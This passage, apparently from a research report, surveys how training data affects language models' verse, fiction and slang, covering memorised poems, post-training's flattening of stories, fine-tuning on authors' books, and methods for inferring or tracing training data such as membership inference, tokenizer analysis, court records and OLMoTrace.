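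Dolma, an open corpus, contained only 46% of the poems that GPT-4 had memorised and about 43% of all the poems tested, so knowing whether a poem was in Dolma barely helped predict whether GPT-4 had memorised it. Walsh and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had more poetry than Dolma contains, perhaps from published books.

In Dolma, an open corpus, the website that supplied the most poems was GitHub, which people use mainly to share computer code. GitHub had at least one line from 740 poems, compared with 733 for Reddit and 256 for the Academy of American Poets' site. A developer could therefore publish the shares of code, books and web pages in its corpus without revealing how much poetry the corpus contained.

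It is unclear whether memorising poems makes a model better at poetry. Walsh and colleagues asked models to identify each poem's form from its text. The table gives GPT-4's scores out of 1 on a measure that is lowered by both missed poems and false alarms.

| Form | Memorised by GPT-4 | Not memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Blank verse | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Couplet | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Elegy | 0.71 | 0.72 |
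| Prose poem | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The results differ by form, and Walsh and colleagues call them inconclusive. Claude 3 Sonnet also identified blank verse more reliably in poems that GPT-4 had memorised than in other poems (0.77 against 0.58). The memorised poems may be clearer examples of the form, or Claude may have memorised them too. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without access to the companies' training data. Recognising a sonnet is also a different skill from writing one, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) leaves the question of how memorisation affects the poems models write to further research.

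Researchers can check for copying more easily when they have the training poems. *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation* (2024) reports on 36 German and English models. None copied a whole four-line stanza from its training poems, and at most 0.15% of any model's couplets were copies. Single lines matched more often, with rates as high as 1.3% even in the two groups of models that copied the fewest. Copying longer passages from those poems therefore explains almost none of the models' verse. But some models, such as Llama 2, had already been pre-trained on an undisclosed corpus, which could contain other sources for their lines.

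### Base models and finished assistants

As with slang, researchers can compare a base model with the assistant made from it to check whether post-training makes stories flat or all alike, although differences in prompting can also affect the results.

West and Potts (2025) found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that base models did better than post-trained models on tasks that call for unpredictable answers, including creative writing. When asked for a random number, the post-trained models tended to choose 7. Their creative writing tended to be more pleasant but less original.

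Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, followed a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through three stages of post-training, using example answers, then preferences, then rewards for answers that a program can check. At each stage, the model continued human stories from partway through. A classifier labelled the main emotion of every sentence, with these results for stories from *The New Yorker*:

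| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Post-training corrected the base model's excessive drama but then went too far the other way. Before post-training, the style of the continuations varied about six times as much between stories as human style did. Afterward, it varied only about half as much as human style. Li and colleagues found a similar loss of emotional intensity in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They had to prompt the base model differently, which could account for some of the first change but not for the later ones. They also did not ask readers whether the stories felt flat.

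It is also unclear why the base model's writing is too dramatic. Li and colleagues suggest that web text contains too much writing from highly emotional genres. Because OLMo's pre-training corpus is public, researchers could test this hypothesis by running the same classifier on the fiction in the corpus.

A model's stories can become less varied without becoming worse. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models write 16 stories for each prompt. The base model produced 6.9 clearly different stories per set by one measure, and the post-trained models produced about 2.6. But GPT-4.1 mini, used as the judge, chose the post-trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

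Their experiment also shows that the choice of post-training data matters. Two versions of Olmo 3 went through the same kinds of post-training with different data. The first version was initially trained on step-by-step reasoning from two other models, and after that stage it had lost 62% of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. The second version was trained on answers from a wider range of sources and had lost 38% after the equivalent stage. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. The second version started from the first version's partly trained model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

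Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced recurring words in models' stories to preference data. Of the 20,000 stories they collected from four current models, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, which include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, along with lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. These words are rare in published literature and in pre-training data, but they occur in preference data that Hamilton and Mimno think all current models are likely to have used. Lighthouse stories are uncommon even there, so a small amount of text seems to have had a very large effect. The link remains an inference for any model whose developer has not said which preference data it used.

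Other experiments suggest that the variety survives in the base model. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a system that switches between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B while writing. Its stories varied more in plot and emotional intensity than the post-trained model's, at similar quality. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes training a single model on the choices such a system makes, and reports better results than switching during writing. Neither method would work if the pre-training corpus had lacked varied writing.

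All these comparisons hold the pre-training corpus fixed, so they cannot show how a different corpus would have changed the results. A base model trained on more novels might write better stories before post-training and might keep more of its variety afterwards. To test this, researchers would need base models that differ only in their corpora.

### Fine-tuning on an author's books

Post-training on carefully chosen writing can also improve a model's style. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by each author. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o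 on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

Readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The table gives the estimated chance that they would choose the AI passage. The figures for the prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
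| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning also removed many of the clichés that had made the prompted models' passages easy to recognise. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a similar reversal among expert readers. A modest amount of further training, at a median cost of $81 per author including the writing itself, was enough to change GPT-4o's usual style, so that style was not a fixed limit set by pre-training.

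It is harder to say how much GPT-4o learned from the fine-tuning books and how much from pre-training. Imitations were no better for authors with more text to train on. Perhaps even the smallest set of books was enough to learn a style. But the pre-training data may also have included these authors, in which case fine-tuning mainly helped the model use what it had already learned. The study did not control for this, and any large collection of books is likely to include such well-known authors.

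Experiments by Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the fine-tuning study, make earlier exposure more plausible. They found that fine-tuning on one author's books could bring back memorised passages by many other authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had this effect, but training on machine-written stories had very little. Fine-tuning on books that the model had probably seen before seems to have reactivated its memory of pre-training. The same process could have restored a literary style without restoring exact sentences.

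Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for copying and found no verbatim reuse of the fine-tuning books, and the AI passages had little wording in common with the authors' originals. This makes memorised text an unlikely explanation for the readers' preference. But they could not check the rest of GPT-4o's training data, so they would have missed a phrase borrowed from another writer.

Researchers could run a better test with an open-data model. They could pre-train two copies, one with an author's books in the corpus and one without, and then fine-tune both on those books. If both copies imitated the author equally well, fine-tuning would be enough to explain the style. If the copy pre-trained on the books did better, pre-training would explain part of the result. It would be less expensive to fine-tune existing models on a writer whose work had never been published, but that would show only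 whether earlier exposure was necessary, not how much it helped.

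## Estimating hidden training data from a model's behaviour

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model with and without an author's books, but they can look for signs of its training data in its probabilities, answers and tokenizer. For a few models, they can also read court records.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The tester needs the text and the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. Pre-training lowers the average of −log p on the corpus, so a text from the corpus should surprise the model less than a comparable text from elsewhere. The simplest score is that average, known as the loss. For a text x of T tokens,

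L(x) = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})].

The tester calculates the model's loss on some texts that cannot have been in its training data, sets a threshold that most of those losses exceed, and labels any text with a loss below the threshold as training data.

Suppose members of a music forum test two seven-word posts. The model saw the first, about polka, once during training. Somebody wrote the second yesterday, but it contains the phrase "ate and left no crumbs", which the model has read in thousands of other places.

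| Unseen post | p | −log p | Seen post | p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 3.00 | the | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| dj | 0.001 | 6.91 | dj | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| ate | 0.01 | 4.61 | played | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| and | 0.3 | 1.20 | far | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| left | 0.5 | 0.69 | too | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| no | 0.9 | 0.11 | much | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| crumbs | 0.95 | 0.05 | polka | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| **Loss** | | **2.37** | | | **3.93** |

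With a threshold of 3, the test gets both posts wrong. No other threshold would get both right, because the unseen post has the lower loss.

A common correction is to subtract the loss under a reference model, a second model that was not trained on the text. This removes the false positive if the reference model also assigns a low loss to the slang phrase. A reference model trained before "left no crumbs" came into use will assign it a high loss, so the false positive remains. The tester therefore needs a reference model whose training data includes the same slang but not the post being tested.

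Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the loss, the reference correction and three other scores on the Pythia models, which were trained on The Pile. They checked how well each score separated passages in the training files from passages The Pile's makers had held back. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No score had an AUC above 0.6 on any source except computer code. On Hacker News, a discussion forum, the best AUC for the largest model was 0.565.

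This is partly because developers usually train a model on each text only about once, among a huge number of others. Unseen texts also share many phrases with seen ones. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia passages appeared in the training data.

Earlier studies had reported better results, but their unseen texts were newer than their seen ones. When Duan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onward as the unseen texts, the best AUC for the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, because the test was now mostly detecting the articles' age. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that most of the recent benchmarks it checked also had severe differences between their seen and unseen texts. This mistake is particularly easy to make with slang, because posts written after a model's training cutoff contain new words. The model will assign these posts lower probability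 than older ones, even if the older ones weren't in its training data either.

Better methods have helped only a little. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, using seen and unseen texts with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. The best AUC was 0.68, and it depended heavily on collections of mathematics problems, where the more effective methods averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else.

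### One document and many

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much a single document changes a model. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training before post-training, inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They then compared the result with the original model, which had otherwise seen the same data. For documents that were new to the model and inserted once, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.022 more than for their uninserted partners. In the forum example, the two posts' losses differ by 1.56, about 70 times as much.

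The loss alone gave an AUC of 0.519. Even with the original model as the reference, which no real tester would have, the method caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It did much better on short posts from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, catching 52% with a threshold set for those posts alone. This is encouraging for forum text, but it required a nearly perfect reference model and unseen posts from the same source. Repetition also made detection easier. The method caught 79% of the academic papers the team had inserted eight times, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. A widely copied lyric should therefore be easier to detect than a post that appeared once.

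Testing many documents together works better than testing them one at a time. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference succeeds on language models only this way. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They would have needed 87 pairs if they had used the published model from just before the final stage as the reference.

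The owner of a forum could supply hundreds of threads, but would also need similar threads that the developer could not have collected. Without them, the test can give a wrong result if the model trained on related text. Academic papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted into the training data still gained 0.042 per token, probably because the model had trained on so many other papers. That was more than the 0.023 that a paper gained from being in the training data itself. Training on one music forum could likewise produce gains on a second forum that the model never trained on.

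All these methods need token probabilities, which companies don't always provide. A tester may have only the chatbot's answers, as Sun and colleagues found with GPT-4.

### Picking out the original wording

The Data Contamination Quiz, which Denitto and Savoldi used in their slang study, needs only a model's answers. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, assume that a model can recognise a text it has memorised among copies with some words replaced by synonyms. Another model writes the copies, and each question also offers "none of the provided options".

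Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the quiz has two rounds. In the first, every version on offer is a reworded copy, and the tester notes which positions the model picks less often than chance. In the second, the tester puts the original in each of those positions in turn. The best result is the upper estimate of how many texts the model has memorised. The lower estimate allows for lucky guesses:

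lower estimate = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the model picks the original, and pₑ is the share on which it picks the same position when the original is absent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57–62% in the slang study. Taking 62% as pₒ and 57% as the corrected score implies a pₑ of about 11%, since (0.62 − 0.11) ÷ (1 − 0.11) = 0.57.

Golchin and Surdeanu checked the quiz by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 examples from each of two new datasets. The models picked out 70–88% of the examples they had seen. When a quiz contained 100 examples the models had not seen, it wrongly indicated memorisation for at most 5%. When they had seen half the examples, the published figures imply that the quiz wrongly flagged 10–26% of the rest. But when Shi and colleagues tried the quiz on OLMo 2's ordinary training data, its AUC averaged 0.49, which is about chance. Models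 probably memorise a small dataset they are deliberately trained on much better than text that appears once among trillions of tokens. The quiz can therefore find text that a model has memorised, but a low score is very weak evidence that the text was absent from the training data.

A high score may also mislead for slang. The original is the only version that a person wrote, so a model with a good sense of slang might choose it because it sounds natural. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that scores on a similar quiz varied greatly between languages for the same dataset, perhaps because some of the reworded copies were poor. Denitto and Savoldi checked their copies by hand, which reduces this risk. They could measure the remaining risk by testing the same models on slang sentences written after the models' cutoffs.

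### Missing names in novels

Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) devised a test for novels that is harder to pass by guessing. In *Speak, Memory*, they took short passages from 571 books, removed a character's name from each, and asked models to supply it. The passages contained no other names, so a person who did not remember the passage could almost never answer correctly. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the model has seen text from the book. GPT-4 recognised many copyrighted novels and did especially well on old classics and popular science fiction and fantasy.

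The scores were higher for books whose passages appeared more often on the web, so a high score doesn't show whether a company had the complete novel or only many quotations from it. A low score is even harder to interpret, because a model may have been trained on a rarely quoted book once and memorized none of the names, as could easily happen with a little-known novel in dialect. The long passages that Liu and colleagues recovered are better evidence of complete books, but the team first had to train the models further, which a company may not allow.

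### Sorting words by what a model knows

For single words, researchers sometimes use a model's knowledge as a substitute for its training data. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, collected 1,127 Chinese internet expressions in a dataset called CHEER. They wanted to test whether models could work out the meaning of new expressions from social media posts, but dating each expression's first appearance was too difficult.

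Huang and colleagues asked each model to define every expression without examples. GPT-4o scored the definitions from 1 to 5, and a score below 3 suggested that the expression was unfamiliar to the model. Three people reviewed the labels and decided by majority vote, which gave each model its own lists of "seen" and "unseen" expressions. When GPT-4o received example posts and a simple prompt, its definitions averaged 3.14 for accuracy on its seen expressions and 2.21 on its unseen ones. The researchers conclude that models rely too much on earlier exposure.

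CHEER's sorting is useful for finding expressions whose meaning a model cannot recall, but it doesn't show which ones were in the training data. In the Korean study by Kim and colleagues, commercial models could define only about a third of the new words from before their cutoffs. CHEER's method would label the rest "unseen", although the corpora probably contained many of them. It can also label an expression "seen" that was not in the training data, if the model guesses the meaning from its parts. The gap between 3.14 and 2.21 may partly reflect difficulty, since an expression that is hard to define alone may also be hard to define from examples.

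### Approximate dates

Researchers can also use the probabilities a model assigns to text to estimate how recent its training data is. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each version's perplexity under a model, removed the most extreme values and averaged the rest for each month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, the month whose versions it predicts best.

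Three families of models trained on The Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of The Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The RedPajama models had an effective cutoff in 2019, although their developer had included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced such differences to old copies of articles in newer web crawls and to duplicates that the developers' software had failed to remove. One of the Falcon models had an effective cutoff around January 2020. Its developer had excluded Wikipedia's own website, but other websites had copied the articles.

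A single published cutoff can give a false impression of how recent a model's slang is. A crawl from 2024 may consist largely of older pages, so a model with that cutoff could have been trained on little slang from the year before. Researchers could check this by measuring the model's perplexity on dated forum posts. Cheng and colleagues did something similar with *New York Times* articles, and found that the models' perplexity began to rise at about the time their web data ended. A rise on forum posts would be harder to interpret, because it could also come from a change in the forum's members or topics.

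*LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a newer method, which estimates a model's training cutoff from its answers to questions about events from different dates. Grok-4's answers were accurate for events up to late 2024, then became less accurate as it refused more questions. Post-training can also teach a model to refuse questions about anything after an official cutoff, so refusals alone may reflect only what the developer taught it. Grok-4's accuracy fell at the same point, which makes late 2024 a credible estimate. Such estimates would have helped Kim and colleagues, who had no published cutoff for some of their models.

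### Proportions from a tokenizer

Many companies publish their tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, even when they publish nothing else about their data. Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, merges it into one token, and repeats this thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore contains information about the sample.

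Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from that order. Suppose that the sample contained only English and Python code, and that α is the share of English. At one step, pair A occurs 30 times per thousand tokens of English and 10 times per thousand tokens of Python. Pair B occurs 10 and 40 times. If the tokenizer merged A first, then A was at least as frequent in the whole sample:

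30α + 10(1 − α) ≥ 10α + 40(1 − α).

This means α is at least 0.6. Other merges give further limits, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the proportions that violate these limits least. The tester needs example texts for every category, and these may differ somewhat from the developer's.

When Hayase and colleagues tested the method on known mixes, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for five languages and about 1.3 points for five kinds of English source. The English sources were web pages, books, academic papers, code and Wikipedia, with no separate category for forums, dialogue or verse. Even with such a category, the 0.68% share of informal text in the earlier filtering example would be smaller than the typical error for English sources.

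When applied to commercial tokenizers, the method put non-English text at 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer and code at roughly 60% for an early Claude tokenizer. It also put books at 7–26% of every tokenizer's data, including GPT-2's, though OpenAI had described GPT-2 as trained on web pages. Hayase and colleagues suggest that books may use a more standard vocabulary than the web does. The "books" category may therefore include any polished prose, so it is poor evidence of how many novels a company used.

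A developer can also train the tokenizer and the model on different mixes of data. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's and added about 28,000 of its own. Hayase and colleagues inferred that the data used to learn the added merges was 48% non-English text and 30% code. Meta's published mix for the model itself had about 8% multilingual text and 17% code. Meta probably chose the extra tokenizer data to improve the tokenizer's handling of other languages, so the result is weak evidence of how much of each language the model was trained on.

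### Court records

Lawsuits can establish facts about training data directly, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. In his June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had downloaded Books3, at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen) and at least two million from another pirate collection, Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions of printed books.

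The ruling did not establish that Anthropic trained Claude on all of these books. The company selected some for training and kept others after deciding not to train on them. A list of downloads is therefore only an upper limit on the training data taken from those collections.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the evidence showed that Meta had downloaded books from pirate libraries, including Library Genesis, and used them to train Llama. But according to the ruling, Llama would reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even in response to prompts designed to extract them. Someone who relied only on the text Llama reproduced could have concluded that Meta had not used the books.

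Court records are the most reliable evidence of training sources that a company has not disclosed, but they cover only what the parties dispute. Both of these cases were about books, so they revealed almost nothing about forums or chat, and neither court had any reason to ask how the books affected Llama's or Claude's writing.

### What these methods can and cannot recover

Outsiders can often show that a model has seen a famous novel or poem. They can also estimate when its training text from a regularly updated source ends, and how a tokenizer's training data was divided between languages and code. If they have token probabilities and good comparison texts, they may be able to show that a developer used a whole archive. The methods are too inaccurate to show whether a model has seen an ordinary forum post or to estimate the share of slang in a corpus.

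Retention rates and discarded text cannot be estimated from a model's behaviour for a more basic reason. As in the earlier filtering example, a filter that removed informal text disproportionately could leave exactly the same corpus as a crawl that contained little of it to begin with. Identical training runs on that corpus would produce identical models, which would give the same answers to every test. Only the developer's records or the unfiltered crawl could show how the corpus came about.

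Even a complete list of the training texts would not show what any of them contributed to a model's slang or verse. Finding that out requires a second model trained without them. Banaei and colleagues had such a pair of models, but they measured how training on a document changed the probability the model assigned to it, not how it changed the model's writing. They could make this comparison only because OLMo 2's developer had published the model's training data, training order and intermediate versions.

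## What open corpora make it possible to establish

When a developer publishes its corpus, outsiders can search the training text, estimate which documents influenced an output, or retrain the model with one thing changed. Retraining gives the strongest evidence about causes but takes the most computation.

### Open-data models in late 2026

Olmo 3 is especially useful for studying filters because Ettinger and colleagues published its corpus at two stages. Outsiders can download both the main training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens and the cleaned pool of about 9 trillion tokens from which the team chose it. The pool contains 9.67 billion web pages, but only 3.15 billion contributed any text to the mix. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands. In one example they give, they dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and used the top 5% seven times. They also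 gave science and software much more weight to raise benchmark scores.

Anyone could compare the pool with the mix to count how much slang or verse this selection left out. The pool excludes pages that earlier rules removed, such as those with too few words, but Common Crawl and the team's filtering code are both public. A researcher could run the code on a sample of the crawl and calculate what share of informal text each step keeps. That would show whether a shortage of slang in Olmo 3's corpus came from uneven filtering or from the crawl itself.

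Marin, a project at the research organisation Open Athena, develops its models in public. On 5 November 2026, its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters, finished pre-training on 18 trillion tokens, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) points readers to a public record of the run that includes its data and the loss the team expected. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) explains that the team started from 152 open datasets, sorted the text into 200 groups by topic and quality, and used about 1,000 small training runs to choose a mix that does well on benchmarks. But most of the text came from a handful of other labs, so a researcher would have to check each lab's own records to find out what it had already filtered out.

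The data mix can also change during training, which a single table of proportions would not show. Marin's retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model describes several unplanned changes, including a switch to a different web corpus after 4.78 trillion tokens.

Apertus is a family of models from Swiss public institutions. The first generation learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which the developers have released with a list of all its training datasets and a copy of the model from each main stage of post-training. Outsiders can test every copy on the same slang and see at which stage the answers change. Apertus is less suitable for studying memorised poems, because its developers designed the original training to suppress word-for-word memorisation. They also left out sites whose owners had opted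 out of crawling, which may have removed some forums and magazines.

Other releases vary in how much they include. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model released with its data mixes, code and copies of the model from every major training stage. Soofi S, the subject of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), uses mostly open data plus one commercially licensed collection. Its developers promise exact figures for each source, so outsiders should learn how much licensed text was used but won't be able to read it. NVIDIA publishes much but not all of the data for its Nemotron models, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models*. The Common Pile is available in full, but its licensing rules probably make it better for studying older verse than current slang.

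### Searching trillions of tokens

OLMoTrace is a search tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) applied it to three OLMo models, including one with 32 billion parameters and 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. Because it searches the model's actual training data, including post-training data, it avoids a weakness of the Creativity Index, which usually has to rely on a substitute corpus.

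The tool uses infini-gram, a search engine that sorts the corpus in advance. Suppose that the whole corpus is "dj ate and left no crumbs and left no note". Infini-gram takes the text from each word to the end and sorts the ten results alphabetically:

- and left no crumbs and left no note
- and left no note
- ate and left no crumbs and left no note
- crumbs and left no note
- dj ate and left no crumbs and left no note
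- left no crumbs and left no note
- left no note
- no crumbs and left no note
- no note
- note

OLMoTrace searches a sorted list that stores only the position in the corpus where each entry begins. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace divides the corpus into parts of up to 500 billion tokens, and about 39 halvings are enough to search each part.

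The same search also finds partial matches. If a model writes "left no doubt", the phrase belongs between "left no crumbs" and "left no note". The longest match can always be found in one of these two neighbours, and here it is "left no". OLMoTrace therefore needs only one search for each starting point in the answer, rather than one for every possible phrase, and it runs these searches in parallel.

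It then processes the matches in five steps:

1. It finds the longest matches and discards any that lie inside a longer one. A match cannot continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. To do this, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and selects those with the lowest results. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
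3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary fits the question and answer.

In a test on 98 conversations, the answers averaged 458 tokens, so OLMoTrace would have kept about 23 matches for an answer of average length. The first three steps, which take most of the computing, took 4.46 seconds on average.

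Some of these choices make OLMoTrace less useful for verse and slang. Because a match stops at a line break, a copied four-line stanza can appear only as separate lines, and the second step may discard a line made up of common words. An exact search for "that" also misses "dat". A researcher could avoid the first two problems by searching the infini-gram index directly, and the spelling problem by listing alternative spellings.

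Liu and colleagues demonstrate OLMoTrace on a story that an OLMo model wrote in the style of Tolkien. The story included "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. This does not prove that the model learned the phrase there, because it could have learned it from another page or put it together from ordinary English. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes. Duan and colleagues' test with unseen Wikipedia passages showed that chance matches are also common.

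A document can also influence an output without sharing any of its wording. For example, a poem about a tired sun could help a model learn to write that the moon went home, but a search for matching phrases would not find that poem.

Searching an open corpus for a phrase is more conclusive when it finds no matches. If "left no crumbs" and its alternative spellings never occur in the complete corpus, a model trained only on that corpus that can explain the phrase must have inferred its meaning. Outsiders can't draw this conclusion about a closed model because they can't search its training data.

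### Estimating influence

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training document counted slightly more or less. Koh and Liang introduced the method to modern machine learning in 2017. Let θ be the model's parameters, L(z, θ) its loss on a training document z, and f(θ) the result to explain, such as the log-probability of a line of verse. The influence of z on that result is

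I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) gives the direction in which the document's loss rises fastest, so training on the document moves the parameters the opposite way. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves around the current parameters, and multiplying by its inverse accounts for how much that movement would raise the loss on the other documents. The gradient ∇f(θ) measures whether the resulting movement makes the line more probable. With n documents in the corpus, the estimated effect of including z is I(z) ÷ n.

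In a model with a single parameter, these terms are ordinary numbers. If ∇f is 2, ∇L is −3 and H is 6, the influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. In a corpus of a million documents, including the document raises the line's log-probability by about 0.000001.

For a real model, the calculation is far too large to do exactly. For a model with seven billion parameters, H would have about 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore treat each layer separately and approximate its part of H with much smaller matrices. They can also reduce the work by calculating influence only for documents selected by an ordinary search, but this may miss a poem from which the model learned a technique if the poem shares no words with the model's output. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions to require too much computation for trillions of tokens, and chose to search for matching text instead.

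The largest study of this kind, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), examined models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence on an output was typically spread over many training passages. In larger models, the most influential passages tended to share the output's ideas more than its exact wording. If the same is true of slang and verse, no single forum or anthology is likely to explain a model's general skill with them. A particular habit may still have a narrow source, as Hamilton and Mimno's findings about lighthouse stories suggest.

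These estimates work best for small changes to the corpus. Removing every forum is a large change, and its effect is not simply the sum of the effects of removing each post, because when one post is removed, the model can still learn the same expression from others.

An estimate for a base model may also not apply to the finished assistant. Banaei and colleagues gave the same post-training to two OLMo 2 models, only one of which had seen certain documents. About nine tenths of the average effect on the documents' probabilities remained afterwards. But the effects of individual documents before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32, so post-training partly changed which documents showed an effect.

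### Retraining with one change

Researchers can measure a cause directly by training two models that differ in only one respect. They do not always have to train both from the beginning. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes taking a saved copy from partway through training, changing some of the text that follows, and repeating the remaining training. If the original run's next batch contained 1,000 uses of "ate" as praise, a researcher could remove them and compare the resulting model with the original. This takes much less computation than a full run, but it cannot remove what the model learned from earlier batches.

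*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large-scale comparison of 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, pre-trained on data that varied in age, filtering and source. Quality filters generally improved scores on standard tasks, while toxicity filters made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognising it. Web pages and books were among the most useful sources. The tests mainly covered question answering and toxicity, so they did not show whether training on books made the models better at writing fiction.

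In 2026, Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models did best on unfiltered text after enough training, which challenged the assumption that quality filters help. The benefit appeared even on fairly standard prose, since they measured success mainly by the loss on C4, educational web pages, and machine-written articles and stories. Unfiltered text might help more with slang, which is closer to the pages that filters discard, but the team did not test this.

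Their experiment also does not isolate informal English. The crawl was multilingual, and the English filter alone removed 72% of its tokens, so much of the text that only the unfiltered model was trained on was probably in other languages. Still, when the team added pages with scrambled word order, at two tokens for every original token, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it had without them. Slang and odd spelling are far closer to ordinary writing than scrambled pages are, so a developer has little reason to expect them to harm a large model.

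A change in pre-training can also affect the finished assistant. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens from Olmo 3's corpus. For some models, they inserted short first-person comments about values into roughly a tenth of the documents. The comments made up only 0.55% of the training text. All the models then received the same post-training.

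Models trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Adding the comments only near the end of pre-training did not have this effect. After the team removed every post-training example that cited certain principles, a model whose pre-training data included those principles still cited them at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never did. This is strong evidence that post-training does not erase everything a model learned earlier.

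But the benefit in the dilemmas depended on post-training examples written in a style similar to that of the comments. By analogy, a model might learn slang well from forums but rarely use it after post-training on formal answers. Minder and colleagues tested values, safety and general abilities, so their experiment does not establish whether this would happen with slang.

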